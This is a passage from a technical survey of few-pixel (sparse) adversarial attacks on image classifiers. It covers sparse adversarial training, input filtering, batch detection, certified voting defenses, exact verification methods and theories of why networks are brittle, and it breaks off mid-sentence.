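The distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can be much larger under a pixel budget. With 120 colour pixels, two perturbations can be up to 26.8 apart in the L2 norm, because together they can change 720 different entries by 1 each. For budgets common in training against other norms on CIFAR-10, the maximum is 6.9 for L1, 3.5 for L-infinity and 1.0 for L2. These figures are upper bounds and do not prove that large jumps happen.

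Zhong and colleagues therefore measured the curvature of the loss around trained networks. It was higher for sparse attacks than for the other three kinds, even with a budget of one pixel, and it increased with the budget. But they had trained the sparse network with one-step sAT and the others with methods that did not overfit, so the high curvature could be a result of the overfitting as well as a cause.

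An experiment with 20-step sAT provides better evidence because it changes only one part of the training. The method normally stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Without this rule, and with a training budget of 40 pixels, the network overfitted and its gradients became larger. With 120 pixels, training broke down. Smoothness is therefore associated with stability, although stopping early also gives the network easier images to learn from.

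### Fast-LS-L0

The method that Zhong and colleagues propose, Fast-LS-L0, makes three additions to one-step training:

1. It uses the sTRADES loss, which balances the unaltered and the attacked image.
2. It replaces the fixed labels with soft ones, a technique called self-adaptive training. Each image's label gradually moves towards the network's own past predictions. If the label gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the network predicts 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", an update that keeps 90% of the old label gives 0.97 and 0.03.
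3. It adds random changes to some pixels of the training image before the attack, so the network also sees changes in places that the one-step attack would not choose.

Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels lower their upper bound on how fast the loss can change, and that mixing in the unaltered image lowers their upper bound on jumps in the loss gradient. The table shows robust accuracy against 20-pixel attacks for different combinations, all with one attack step.

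| Loss | No additions | Random pixel changes | Soft labels from past predictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Weighted sum of clean and attacked loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES, attack maximises cross-entropy | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| sTRADES, attack maximises the KL term | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Soft labels helped more than the weighted sum, which on its own hardly improved on sAT. sTRADES did much better than sAT even without additions. The second term of its loss compares the network's prediction for the attacked image with its prediction for the original, so the prediction for the original already acts as a soft label.

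The best one-step version reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. With the same additions, 20-step sTRADES reached 65.5% but took 5 hours and 22 minutes. On ImageNet-100 with 200 pixels, the one-step method reached 72.4% in 44 hours, and the 20-step method reached 77.8% in 360 hours.

This comparison leaves out accuracy on unaltered images. Fast-LS-L0's robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of the original 20-step sTRADES, but its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 7.3 points lower (82.5% versus 89.8%).

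Fast-LS-L0 seems less affected by gradient masking than sTRADES, since its scores under Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS were similar. But Zhong and colleagues leave patches and other shapes to future work. Patches greatly lowered the scores of sTRADES and sAT, so the 63.0% and 72.4% may also be far too high.

### Cleaning the image first

Another approach repairs the image before it reaches the classifier. A median filter replaces each pixel's value in each channel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, one white pixel among eight dark ones is never the middle value, so the filter removes it.

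An attacker who knows about the filter can group the pixels. A solid white 3 by 3 patch on a dark background survives as a plus sign of five pixels, because at least six of the nine pixels in the 3 by 3 block centred on each of these five are white. Grouping weakens the attack only slightly on ordinary networks, but the patch tests used no filter, so they do not measure how well patches get through one. A fair test would run the attack on the filter and the network together.

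In 2018, Bafna and colleagues proposed a more elaborate repair. Most of the content of a typical image lies in a few large Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves. Their method looks for a few such coefficients that fit all but a small number of pixels. They proved that the recovered coefficients stay close to the true ones however the attacker changes those pixels, but a classifier can still make an error on an image that is only close to the original. They tested the method against existing attacks, including JSMA. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence with an attack designed to take the repair into account.

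Delgosha and colleagues studied a simpler setting in which the examples of each class follow a Gaussian distribution around a centre. A linear classifier adds up one contribution from each feature. Their truncated version leaves out the k largest and the k smallest contributions. Suppose the contributions are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and a positive sum means the correct class. An attacker who changes the first to −5 moves the ordinary sum from 0.7 to −4.6. With k = 1, the truncated sum leaves out −5 and one of the 0.2s. The rest add up to 0.2, which still gives the correct class.

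This analysis considers the worst possible change to a limited number of features, so it covers attackers who know the method. It does not carry over directly to photographs, whose classes do not follow Gaussian distributions, or to deep networks, which do not simply add up one contribution per pixel.

### Detecting a batch of attacked images

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and raises an alarm instead. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whole batches of incoming images. Their detector compares the network's internal features for a batch with those for a set of clean images, using two measures:

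- The first compares how widely the features spread. Attacked images may cluster more tightly or more loosely than clean ones.
- The second adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features vary in response. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, where the features may be less stable.

The detector combines the two differences into one number. To set the threshold, it repeatedly mixes the clean and incoming images, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the number. It raises an alarm if the original number exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches. A harmless change that affects these measures, such as different lighting, could also set it off.

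On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every batch of 50 images that had all been attacked with Sparse-PGD, whether the attack changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per image. Attacks are harder to detect when they affect a smaller share of the batch. In tests with dense attacks, the detector flagged 90% of batches when two fifths of the images were attacked, but only 35% when one fifth were. An attacker who needs only one misclassified image could therefore hide it among unmodified images. Even if the detector flagged the batch, it would not identify which image to remove.

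Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to fool the classifier while keeping the combined number low. This reduced the detection rate from 100% to 81.8% with batches of ten images, but the rate was still 99.8% with batches of 20. However, this attacker could make only dense changes of up to 4/255. The perfect score against Sparse-PGD applies to an attacker who ignores the detector. A natural next test would be to add the detector's number to the loss of a sparse attack.

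## Certificates and exact verification against few-pixel changes

Attacks can only show that a network is not robust. On sTRADES, for example, patches caused errors that searches for scattered pixels had missed. A certificate rules out such missed errors because it covers every change to at most k pixels of an image, whatever their colours or arrangement. Certified defences therefore give a lower bound on robustness, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes.

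There are two main ways to get a certificate. One is to build a classifier whose design makes the proof easy, usually by taking a vote over many partial views of the image. The other is to take an ordinary network and check all the allowed changes to the image, many at a time.

### Voting on images with most pixels removed

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, introduced a voting method that works as follows:

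1. Keep s of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and remove the rest.
2. Classify what remains with a base network.
3. Repeat this for many random copies and return the class with the most votes.

The base network trains on images with most pixels removed. To let it distinguish removed pixels from black ones, Levine and Feizi encode each grey value v as the pair (v, 1 − v). White is (1, 0), black is (0, 1), and a removed pixel is (0, 0).

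Now suppose an attacker changes k pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is identical to the copy from the original image, so the base network gives the same vote. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can vote differently. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, a random copy avoids all the changed pixels with probability C(d − k, s) / C(d, s). The share of votes for any class can therefore rise or fall by at most

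Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s) / C(d, s).

If the leading class's share p is above 0.5 + Δ, that class keeps its majority after any change to k pixels. This holds for any base network, however the attacker picks the pixels and colours.

If each copy of an MNIST image keeps 45 of the 784 pixels, the probability that it avoids eight changed pixels is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 = 0.622,

because the first changed pixel must be among the 739 removed ones, the second among the remaining 738, and so on. Δ is then 0.378, so a class needs more than 87.8% of the votes for an eight-pixel certificate. A digit with 93% of the votes would keep at least 55.2%. A one-pixel certificate needs only 55.7%.

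The winning class can also stay ahead without keeping a majority. If the two leading classes have shares p₁ and p₂, the condition p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ is enough. With shares of 80% and 2%, the gap of 78 points is more than twice 37.8, so the image is certified against changes to eight pixels even though 80% is below the 87.8% required by the majority condition. Levine and Feizi used the majority condition in their experiments. The gap condition requires reliable bounds on the shares of all classes at once, which can increase the estimation error when there are many classes.

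### How many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes the base network more accurate, but also makes each changed pixel appear in more copies. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST. The second and third columns follow from the formula, and the last two are Levine and Feizi's results.

| Pixels kept | Δ for 8 changed pixels | Largest size a unanimous vote could certify | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified size |
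|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.098 | 52 pixels | 74.9% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.188 | 26 pixels | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 0.378 | 11 pixels | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 0.528 | 7 pixels | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 0.666 | 5 pixels | 98.8% | 4 |

With ten pixels kept, a unanimous vote would certify 52 changed pixels, but ten pixels show too little of the digit for the base network's votes to agree. With 100 kept, the votes agree more often, but six changed pixels could affect more than half of the copies. Keeping 40 or 45 pixels gave the best median. The medians treat every misclassified image as worse than zero, so a median of 8 means that at least half of all test images were classified correctly and certified for at least eight changed pixels.

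### Estimating the vote from a sample

There are about 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to count every vote. Levine and Feizi first classify 1,000 random copies to find the leading class. They then classify another 10,000 to calculate, with 95% confidence, a lower limit on that class's share of all the votes. The second step uses new copies because a class that led the first sample partly by luck would otherwise get an inflated estimate.

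If 8,900 of the 10,000 copies vote for the leading class, the lower limit is about 88.5%, enough to certify eight pixels. With 8,800 votes, the estimated share is 88.0%, above the 87.8% required for eight pixels, but the lower limit is only about 87.5%, so the image gets a smaller certificate. A sample of 100 copies with 89 votes would give a lower limit of about 82%, enough for six pixels.

The certificate for each image therefore has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Using more copies allows higher confidence without much loss. When Levine and Feizi used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence on MNIST and ImageNet, the median certified sizes stayed the same.

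Ordinary predictions also rely on sampled votes. The classifier abstains when the votes for the leading classes are too close, which happened on 0.45% of MNIST images with 45 pixels kept. The main practical drawback is the amount of computation, since the experiments ran the base network 10,000 times for each prediction.

### Certified sizes and lost accuracy

The loss of accuracy is larger on photographs. The table compares the voting classifiers with ordinary networks on unaltered images.

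| Dataset and pixels kept | Ordinary network's accuracy | Voting classifier's accuracy | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 75 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 150 | 93.0% | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet, 500 | 76.2% | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet, 2,000 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 11 |

On CIFAR-10, part of the loss comes from overfitting. With 75 pixels kept, the base network classified 99.3% of the reduced training images correctly but only 74.1% of the reduced test images. The overfitting surprised Levine and Feizi because the network rarely sees the same selection of pixels twice. A larger network gave nearly the same result.

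The ImageNet medians, which come from 400 images, depend heavily on accuracy. With 500 pixels kept, the classifier labeled barely half of the images correctly, so the median over all images was zero. Among correctly classified images, the medians were 63, 33 and 16 pixels for the three settings. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 69, 34 and 17 pixels, so these results were close to the method's limit. A better base network could classify more images correctly, but it could hardly raise the number of pixels certified for a typical correctly classified image unless it also worked with fewer kept pixels.

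### The gap between certificate and attack

To test how conservative the certificates are, Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier that keeps 45 pixels. They ran the pointwise attack, which uses only the predicted label, on 275 test images and counted an abstention as a success. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, while the median certificate was 8. The true median number of changes needed is probably between these figures. It may be well below 31, because Sparse-RS later found many more errors than the pointwise attack on two other MNIST classifiers.

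Levine and Feizi also compare their 8-pixel certificate with the 9 pixels that the same attack needed on an unprotected network, and take the similarity as evidence that the certificate is tight. But the two figures come from different classifiers, and on the certified classifier the attack needed almost four times as many pixels as the certificate guaranteed.

### Random noise and better bounds

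Lee and colleagues developed another voting certificate at about the same time, in 2019. Their method replaces the unselected pixels with random values instead of marking them as removed, so the base network's input doesn't show which pixels are real. According to Levine and Feizi, its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 for the method that marks pixels as removed. The ImageNet gap is wider still, because Lee and colleagues counted colour channels separately, so their certificate covers only one channel of one pixel.

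Levine and Feizi estimated how much information the noise destroys. They set both methods to certify one changed entry of an ImageNet photograph at the same vote share, so each copy keeps about a tenth of the 150,528 entries. If every possible image were equally likely, a copy with removed entries would carry 116,168 bits of information about the original, and a noisy copy about 50,590.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, kept Levine and Feizi's classifier but improved the analysis. They proved that when only the top class counts, their certified size is the largest that can be derived from the vote shares alone. For any larger change, some base network with the same shares would produce a different prediction or a tie. A particular network may still be more robust than that, which helps explain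 how the gap between 8 and 31 pixels can arise. Certifying larger changes would require more information about the network or a different kind of vote.

They round the estimated limits because every vote share is a whole number of copies divided by the number of possible copies. This can make their bound for the top class slightly larger than Levine and Feizi's, but an MNIST image has about 10⁷³ possible copies, so the rounding makes practically no difference there.

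The main addition is a certificate that the correct class stays among the top few predictions. An attacker can push it out of the top three only if three other classes overtake it, and those classes have to share the votes that the attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can change 20% of the votes (Δ = 0.2), the correct class has 40%, and its closest rivals have 30%, 10% and 5%. The second and third rivals start with 15% between them and can gain at most 20 points together, so at least one of them ends with no more than 17.5%. The correct class keeps at least 20%, so it stays in the top three, although it could lose first place. Treating each rival separately would not prove this, because the third rival alone could rise from 5% to 25%.

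On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct class stays in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker changes five pixels. An earlier L2 certificate, converted to a pixel count, covered only 9.0%. The converted certificate is weaker because completely changing five colour pixels can produce an L2 norm of 3.9, and an L2 certificate of that size must also cover dense changes with the same norm.

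### A separate model for each part of the image

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid random sampling by dividing the pixels into fixed groups that do not overlap. They train a separate model on each group, and the models vote. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can affect only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. The prediction is safe against k changed pixels if

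2k < votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up.

Suppose 41 of 60 models vote for "cat" and 12 for "dog". The gap is 29, so the certificate covers 14 pixels. Even if each of the 14 changes switched a vote from "cat" to "dog", "cat" would still win by 27 to 26.

This certificate has no sampling error and needs only one pass through each model. Since each model also trains only on its own pixels, the same count holds if the attacker altered those pixels in the training images. The trade-off resembles the one in randomized ablation. With more groups, each changed pixel affects a smaller share of the votes, but each model receives less of the image. If an MNIST image were divided among 60 models, each would receive only about 13 pixels.

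### Covering every set of pixels

Voting certificates apply only to classifiers built for voting. An exact verifier for an ordinary network either proves that no allowed change causes an error or finds one that does. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) presents such a verifier, called Calzone.

Existing verifiers can often prove that a network's prediction stays the same whatever values a chosen set of pixels takes, as long as the other pixels stay fixed. Once k exceeds two, there are too many sets of k pixels to verify each one separately. Calzone instead checks larger sets, because if no change to a set of 50 pixels can alter the prediction, no change to any four of them can either.

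For example, take an image with seven pixels, of which an attacker may change two. There are 21 possible pairs, but these seven sets of three contain them all:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

If the verifier proves all seven sets safe, the image is robust to any two-pixel change. If it fails on {2,4,6}, there may still be no two-pixel attack, because the error might require changing all three pixels, or the verifier's estimate might be too rough. The program then checks {2,4}, {2,6} and {4,6} separately. If one of these pairs also fails, a slower exact solver determines whether changing those two pixels can cause an error. With one failed set and three safe pairs, the program makes ten checks instead of 21.

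The savings are much larger on real images. An MNIST digit has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, and one set of 50 pixels contains 230,300 of them. Covering them all would take at least 67,800 sets of 50. Larger sets reduce this number, but the verifier fails on them more often, which creates extra work.

Calzone's successor, CoVerD, chooses its sets more efficiently. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD and reported that it reduced average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1. CoVerD compares possible coverings by predicting how large their sets will be, without first building each covering.

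### Counting only the pixels that can change

CoVerD uses a fast verifier, GPUPoly, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the output of every unit in the network. It originally assumed that all the pixels in a set could change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, tightened these bounds by allowing only k of the set's pixels to change.

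Their example has three pixels with values −0.3, 0 and 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. One unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 for this image. Changing the three pixels separately can lower the result by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower limit is 3.95 − 15.95 = −12. If only two may change, subtracting the two largest reductions gives 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Attacks on linear classifiers rank pixels in the same way, and here the ranking finds the worst case at each unit. In the rest of the example network, this small improvement raises the lower limit on the final output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive when at most two pixels change.

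Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also worked out the smallest convex set that contains every allowed k-pixel change. For greyscale images, it consists of all valid images for which

Σᵢ (change in pixel i) / (largest possible change in that direction) ≤ k.

For colour images, each pixel counts by its largest such fraction over the three channels. The condition resembles an L1 budget, except that it measures each change relative to the room available. The method must also keep pixel values within their valid range. Without this restriction, it could put the whole budget into the most sensitive pixel, and the lower limit in the example would fall to 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. In high dimensions, removing the restriction adds almost nothing to the set's volume but still makes the limits much worse.

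### What exact verification has reached

Exact verification can determine how often changing one pixel is enough to make a given network misclassify an image, whereas the one-pixel attack gives only a lower bound. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used Calzone to count how many of the first 100 test images were robust for each of eight networks. A small CIFAR-10 network classified 70 images correctly, and nine of those (13%) were vulnerable to a one-pixel change. On each of five MNIST networks, only one to five of the correctly classified images were vulnerable. These rates cannot be compared directly with those of the one-pixel attack because the networks are different.

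Fast certification can miss many robust images, so an image without a certificate may still be robust. In the same test, when the tightened GPUPoly had to consider all pixels at once, it certified 94 of the 97 robust images on one fully connected MNIST network, but none of the 94 on a large convolutional MNIST network and none of the 61 on the CIFAR-10 network.

The tighter limits were much more useful within CoVerD, where each check covers at most 200 pixels. On the hardest tests, they made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The table shows one of three runs on the first ten test images for five networks. The times are for images that the program proved robust, using eight graphics processors and a five-hour timeout per image.

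| Network | Pixels changed | Images proved robust | Images with an error | CoVerD | With tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4 | 8 | 2 | 24–247 min | 3–74 min |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 6 | 6 | 3 | 27 to over 300 min | 3–194 min |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 3 | 9 | 0 | 13–252 min | 11–216 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 5 | 2 | 20–70 min | 4–31 min |
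| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 3 | 5 | 4 | 41–225 min | 26–158 min |

Fashion-MNIST has greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The table omits one of its images, which remained undecided after five hours, and the images that the networks had misclassified. Vulnerable images usually took only a few minutes, since the program can stop at the first error.

These budgets are still far below the 20 pixels common in attacks on CIFAR-10. Covering every combination of three pixels in a CIFAR-10 image takes at least 136 sets of 200 pixels. For combinations of 20 pixels, the verifier would have to check at least about 340 trillion such sets, even if it could prove each one safe at the first attempt.

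## What sparse attacks show about brittleness, compared with dense ones

Changing one pixel can be at least as large a change as altering the whole image. The table compares four perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, each at its maximum size.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | Largest change to an entry | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, all three channels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 20 pixels, all three channels | 20 | 1 | 60 | 7.75 |
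| Every entry by 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget | 1,024 | 0.031 | 96 | 1.74 |
| The usual L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly | 1,024 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.5 |

Changing one pixel can be as large a change in L2 norm as moving every entry by 8/255, and more than three times the usual L2 budget. The one-pixel change reaches its maximum norm of 1.73 only if all three channels move across their full range, such as from black to white. In the successful CIFAR-10 attacks by Su and colleagues, each channel moved by about half its range, which still gives an average L2 norm of at least 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the network.

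The two kinds of test also move the image in different directions. A one-pixel change and a change of 8/255 to every entry are almost equally long, but the one-pixel change alters only three of the 3,072 entries. The cosine of the angle between them is at most √(3/3072), or 0.031, so they are nearly at right angles. For 20 pixels, the angle is at least 82 degrees. A network can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

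### Many small effects or one large one

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the large number of input entries. The blog post *an economics analogy for why adversarial examples work* (2016) describes this as an economy of scale. If every entry of a linear classifier's input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the margin falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score falls by 0.25 for an MNIST digit, 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 47 for an ImageNet photograph, though no single pixel value changes noticeably.

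Su and colleagues argued that this accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations, since changing one pixel was enough to cause an error on many images. The size comparison weakens their argument, because that pixel changed by a large amount. Their result shows that an error does not require changes to many input entries, but it provides little evidence about errors in which no entry changes by more than 8/255. Accumulation remains a good explanation for those errors.

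Small effects may also add up inside the network when an attack changes only one pixel. The first layer of the VGG16 that Su and colleagues attacked has 64 filters of 3 by 3, so one pixel can influence 576 of that layer's outputs. If later layers add up many small changes in those outputs, one-pixel and dense attacks cause errors in much the same way. The propagation maps by Vargas and Su cannot confirm or rule this out, because they do not show which class a change makes more likely.

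### Why about as many entries as classes may be enough

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, asked how many entries an attacker needs in order to reach any chosen class. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of entries in which they differ, which is the L0 norm of the perturbation. For a network with m classes, their answer is about m. The argument constructs an attack:

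1. Take the original image x and any image y that the network assigns to the target class. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the network's m outputs on the way. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the outputs follow a path of straight segments.
2. Go back to x and freeze all but m of its entries. Close to x, the outputs depend linearly on these m entries, through an m by m table of slopes.
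3. Solve the m equations for the changes to the m entries that move the outputs along the recorded path.
4. Follow the path until a ReLU switches on or off. The slopes change there, so solve the equations again and continue.

The altered x ends up giving exactly the same outputs as y. The attack may have adjusted x thousands of times, but it always changes the same m entries, so the L0 norm of the perturbation never exceeds m.

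For example, suppose a network has two outputs. Raising one input entry by 1 raises the outputs by 2 and 1, and raising another entry by 1 raises them by 1 and 3. To lower the first output by 1 and raise the second by 2, the attacker changes the two entries by a and b, where 2a + b = −1 and a + 3b = 2. This gives a = −1 and b = 1. If the attacker could change only one entry, there would usually be no solution.

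The search can get stuck at a point where a ReLU switches if the slopes on each side send it back to the other side. With one extra entry, for a total of m + 1, each step has a line of solutions, part of which lies beyond the switching point. Shamir and colleagues did not prove that the search always finishes, because its steps could keep shrinking.

The method was tested on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. Changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images made the network give a 7 the same outputs as each of the other nine digits in turn. The method failed with 10 pixels.

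The argument assumes that entries can take any value. Without limits, changing one entry is enough to break almost any two-class linear classifier, since an entry with a weight of only 0.01 can remove a margin of 1 by moving 100. When each entry could move by at most 1, the earlier linear example with 1,000 features needed 4 changes, or 78 when all the weights were equal. Shamir and colleagues also infer that adversarial training should not remove such examples, because it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise linearity. That inference also relies on unlimited values, and training on Sparse-PGD perturbations did make networks harder to fool with valid pixel values.

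Real attacks loosely support the prediction. Carlini and Wagner needed to change an average of 16 pixels to reach a given class on MNIST, and 410 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But an attacker who wants a particular label doesn't have to control every output.

### High-dimensional results and what they assume

Another line of theory relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. For example, about half of all possible sequences of 1,024 coin tosses have at least 512 heads, and about 98% are at most 32 changes away from having that many. If a classifier misclassified the sequences with at least 512 heads, almost every input would be within 32 changes of an error.

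The same holds for any set that isn't too small. If an image's n pixels are independent of each other and a classifier errs on a share α of images, then all but a share β of images lie within

√(n/2) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))

changed pixels of an error. With an error rate of 5%, at least half of all images would be within about 58 pixels of an error at CIFAR-10's size, and within about 406 at ImageNet's. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019, for any classifier with some initial error and any sufficiently concentrated distribution of inputs. The number of changes again grows with √n.

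Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2018. As Shamir and colleagues summarise it, any classifier of images with valid pixel values has untargeted adversarial examples that change at most a constant multiple of √n pixels. The theorem assumes that each class occupies a large part of the space of possible images.

Photographs do not meet these conditions. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so they are far from independent, and natural images make up a minute fraction of all possible ones. Shamir and colleagues object that the natural images of a class could all lie far from the boundaries of its region, and the theorem would then not cover them. The bounds are also too loose to explain the attacks. GreedyFool changed a median of 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet, far fewer than the bounds of 58 and 406.

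### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir returned to the question two years later in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021). The paper starts from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. Turning a cat image into the nearest photograph of another class by moving along the surface takes a large change, but a small change perpendicular to the surface is enough to cross the boundary.

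They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary. It fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. They also approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and split dense perturbations into two parts. In their examples, the part pointing off the surface was almost enough to change the prediction, while the part along the surface barely affected the logits.

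The model covers only two classes and the L2 norm, so it does not directly predict few-pixel errors. Few-pixel changes mostly point off the surface, but so does almost any change to an image, including harmless noise. If the surface has k dimensions and the image has n entries, then on average k/n of the squared length of a single-entry change lies along the surface. If k is a tenth of n, the other nine tenths point away from it.

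The model extends to sparse attacks if we also assume that the boundary is flat and that the shortest path to it spreads the change evenly over all n entries. If that path has L2 length r, an attacker can also cross the boundary by fully changing about r√n entries. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached chosen classes on CIFAR-10 with an average norm of 0.39, which gives 22 entries, or 8 pixels. This is close to what sparse attacks need. The agreement may be partly luck, because the sparse change has about 12 times the L2 norm of the dense one, and boundaries are only locally flat.

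Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. Their main evidence is that a network trained only on adversarial images, labelled with the wrong classes the attack aimed for, still classifies ordinary test images fairly well. Shamir and colleagues attribute this result to a shift of the whole surface, and consider the two views compatible. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) presents these theories together and describes the cause of adversarial examples as an open problem. Repeating the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with few-pixel perturbations would test whether the changed pixels carry information about the wrong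 class.

A newer explanation of brittleness is based on the geometry of the regions that networks assign to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and collected images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with over 90% probability. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture is likely to lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

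That test used dense changes of up to 8/255, so it is unclear whether the relationship holds for few-pixel attacks. The supporting calculation is also loose. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to a full-dimensional region is about 50, which is an L2 distance of about 7. This is four times the largest L2 norm that the 8/255 budget allows, though it is close to the L2 norm of repainting 20 pixels. Salvatore and colleagues could extend the test by measuring the dimensions for networks trained against sparse attacks with a method such as sTRADES.

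### Where the changed pixels fall

If sparse attacks exploit what a network has learned about objects, the changed pixels should fall on meaningful parts of the image. *SparseFool* reports some signs of this. In ImageNet photographs of animals, the changes clustered around important areas such as the head, but they often spread to other parts and did not consistently hit the eyes, ears or nose. On CIFAR-10, they often fell where the wrong class would have a distinctive feature. When a bird was misclassified as a plane, the changed pixels seemed to represent wings, a tail or a turbine, and when the wrong class was a deer, they resembled antlers.

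Modas calls this a "qualitative correlation" between the changed pixels and the features of the image. The evidence comes from looking at examples, without a count or a comparison with random positions. People readily see antlers in a few dark pixels above a head, particularly when they know the wrong class is "deer". A fairer test would be to have viewers guess the wrong class from the changed pixels alone.

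*SparseFool* also interprets the transfer of perturbations between networks as a sign that the networks share some semantic information. The paper measured how often random changes fool these networks, and the table shows both results. Each row gives the share of images on which a network's prediction changed.

| Network under attack | Random entries | Made for VGG-16 | Made for ResNet-101 | Made for DenseNet-161 |
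|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 100% | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% | 100% | 17.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 100% |

In three of the six transfers, the perturbations did worse than random changes. They did better in the other three, but those perturbations had been made for a network that needs more changed pixels than the one under attack (the median is about 90 for VGG-16, 115 for ResNet-101 and 146 for DenseNet-161). The random changes matched the smaller count of the network under attack. The comparison is rough because the random changes also used only extreme values. Still, these transfer rates are weak evidence of shared features, since the number of changed pixels could explain most of the pattern.

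### Random changes to a few pixels

Random few-pixel noise is far weaker than an attack, but a 10 to 18% error rate is high for noise that changes well under 1% of the image. The rates include images the network had already misclassified, and many of the others were probably close to a decision boundary. Even so, a camera with a hundred or so faulty pixels might cause such errors without an attacker. The random one-pixel search on Kaggle's images succeeded more often, but it made many attempts per image.

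In the linear example with ten strong features, sparse and dense random changes are about equally weak. If every feature moves as far as in the smallest successful dense attack, but in a random direction, the margin of 1 typically changes by only about 0.08. Moving four random features in the harmful direction, instead of the four that the sparse attack chose, lowers the margin by 0.05 on average. A dense attack therefore depends on moving every feature in the right direction, while a sparse attack depends mainly on which features it changes.

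### Between L1 and L2

A sharp line between sparse and dense attacks is partly a matter of which norms researchers test. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, limited the norm

(|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

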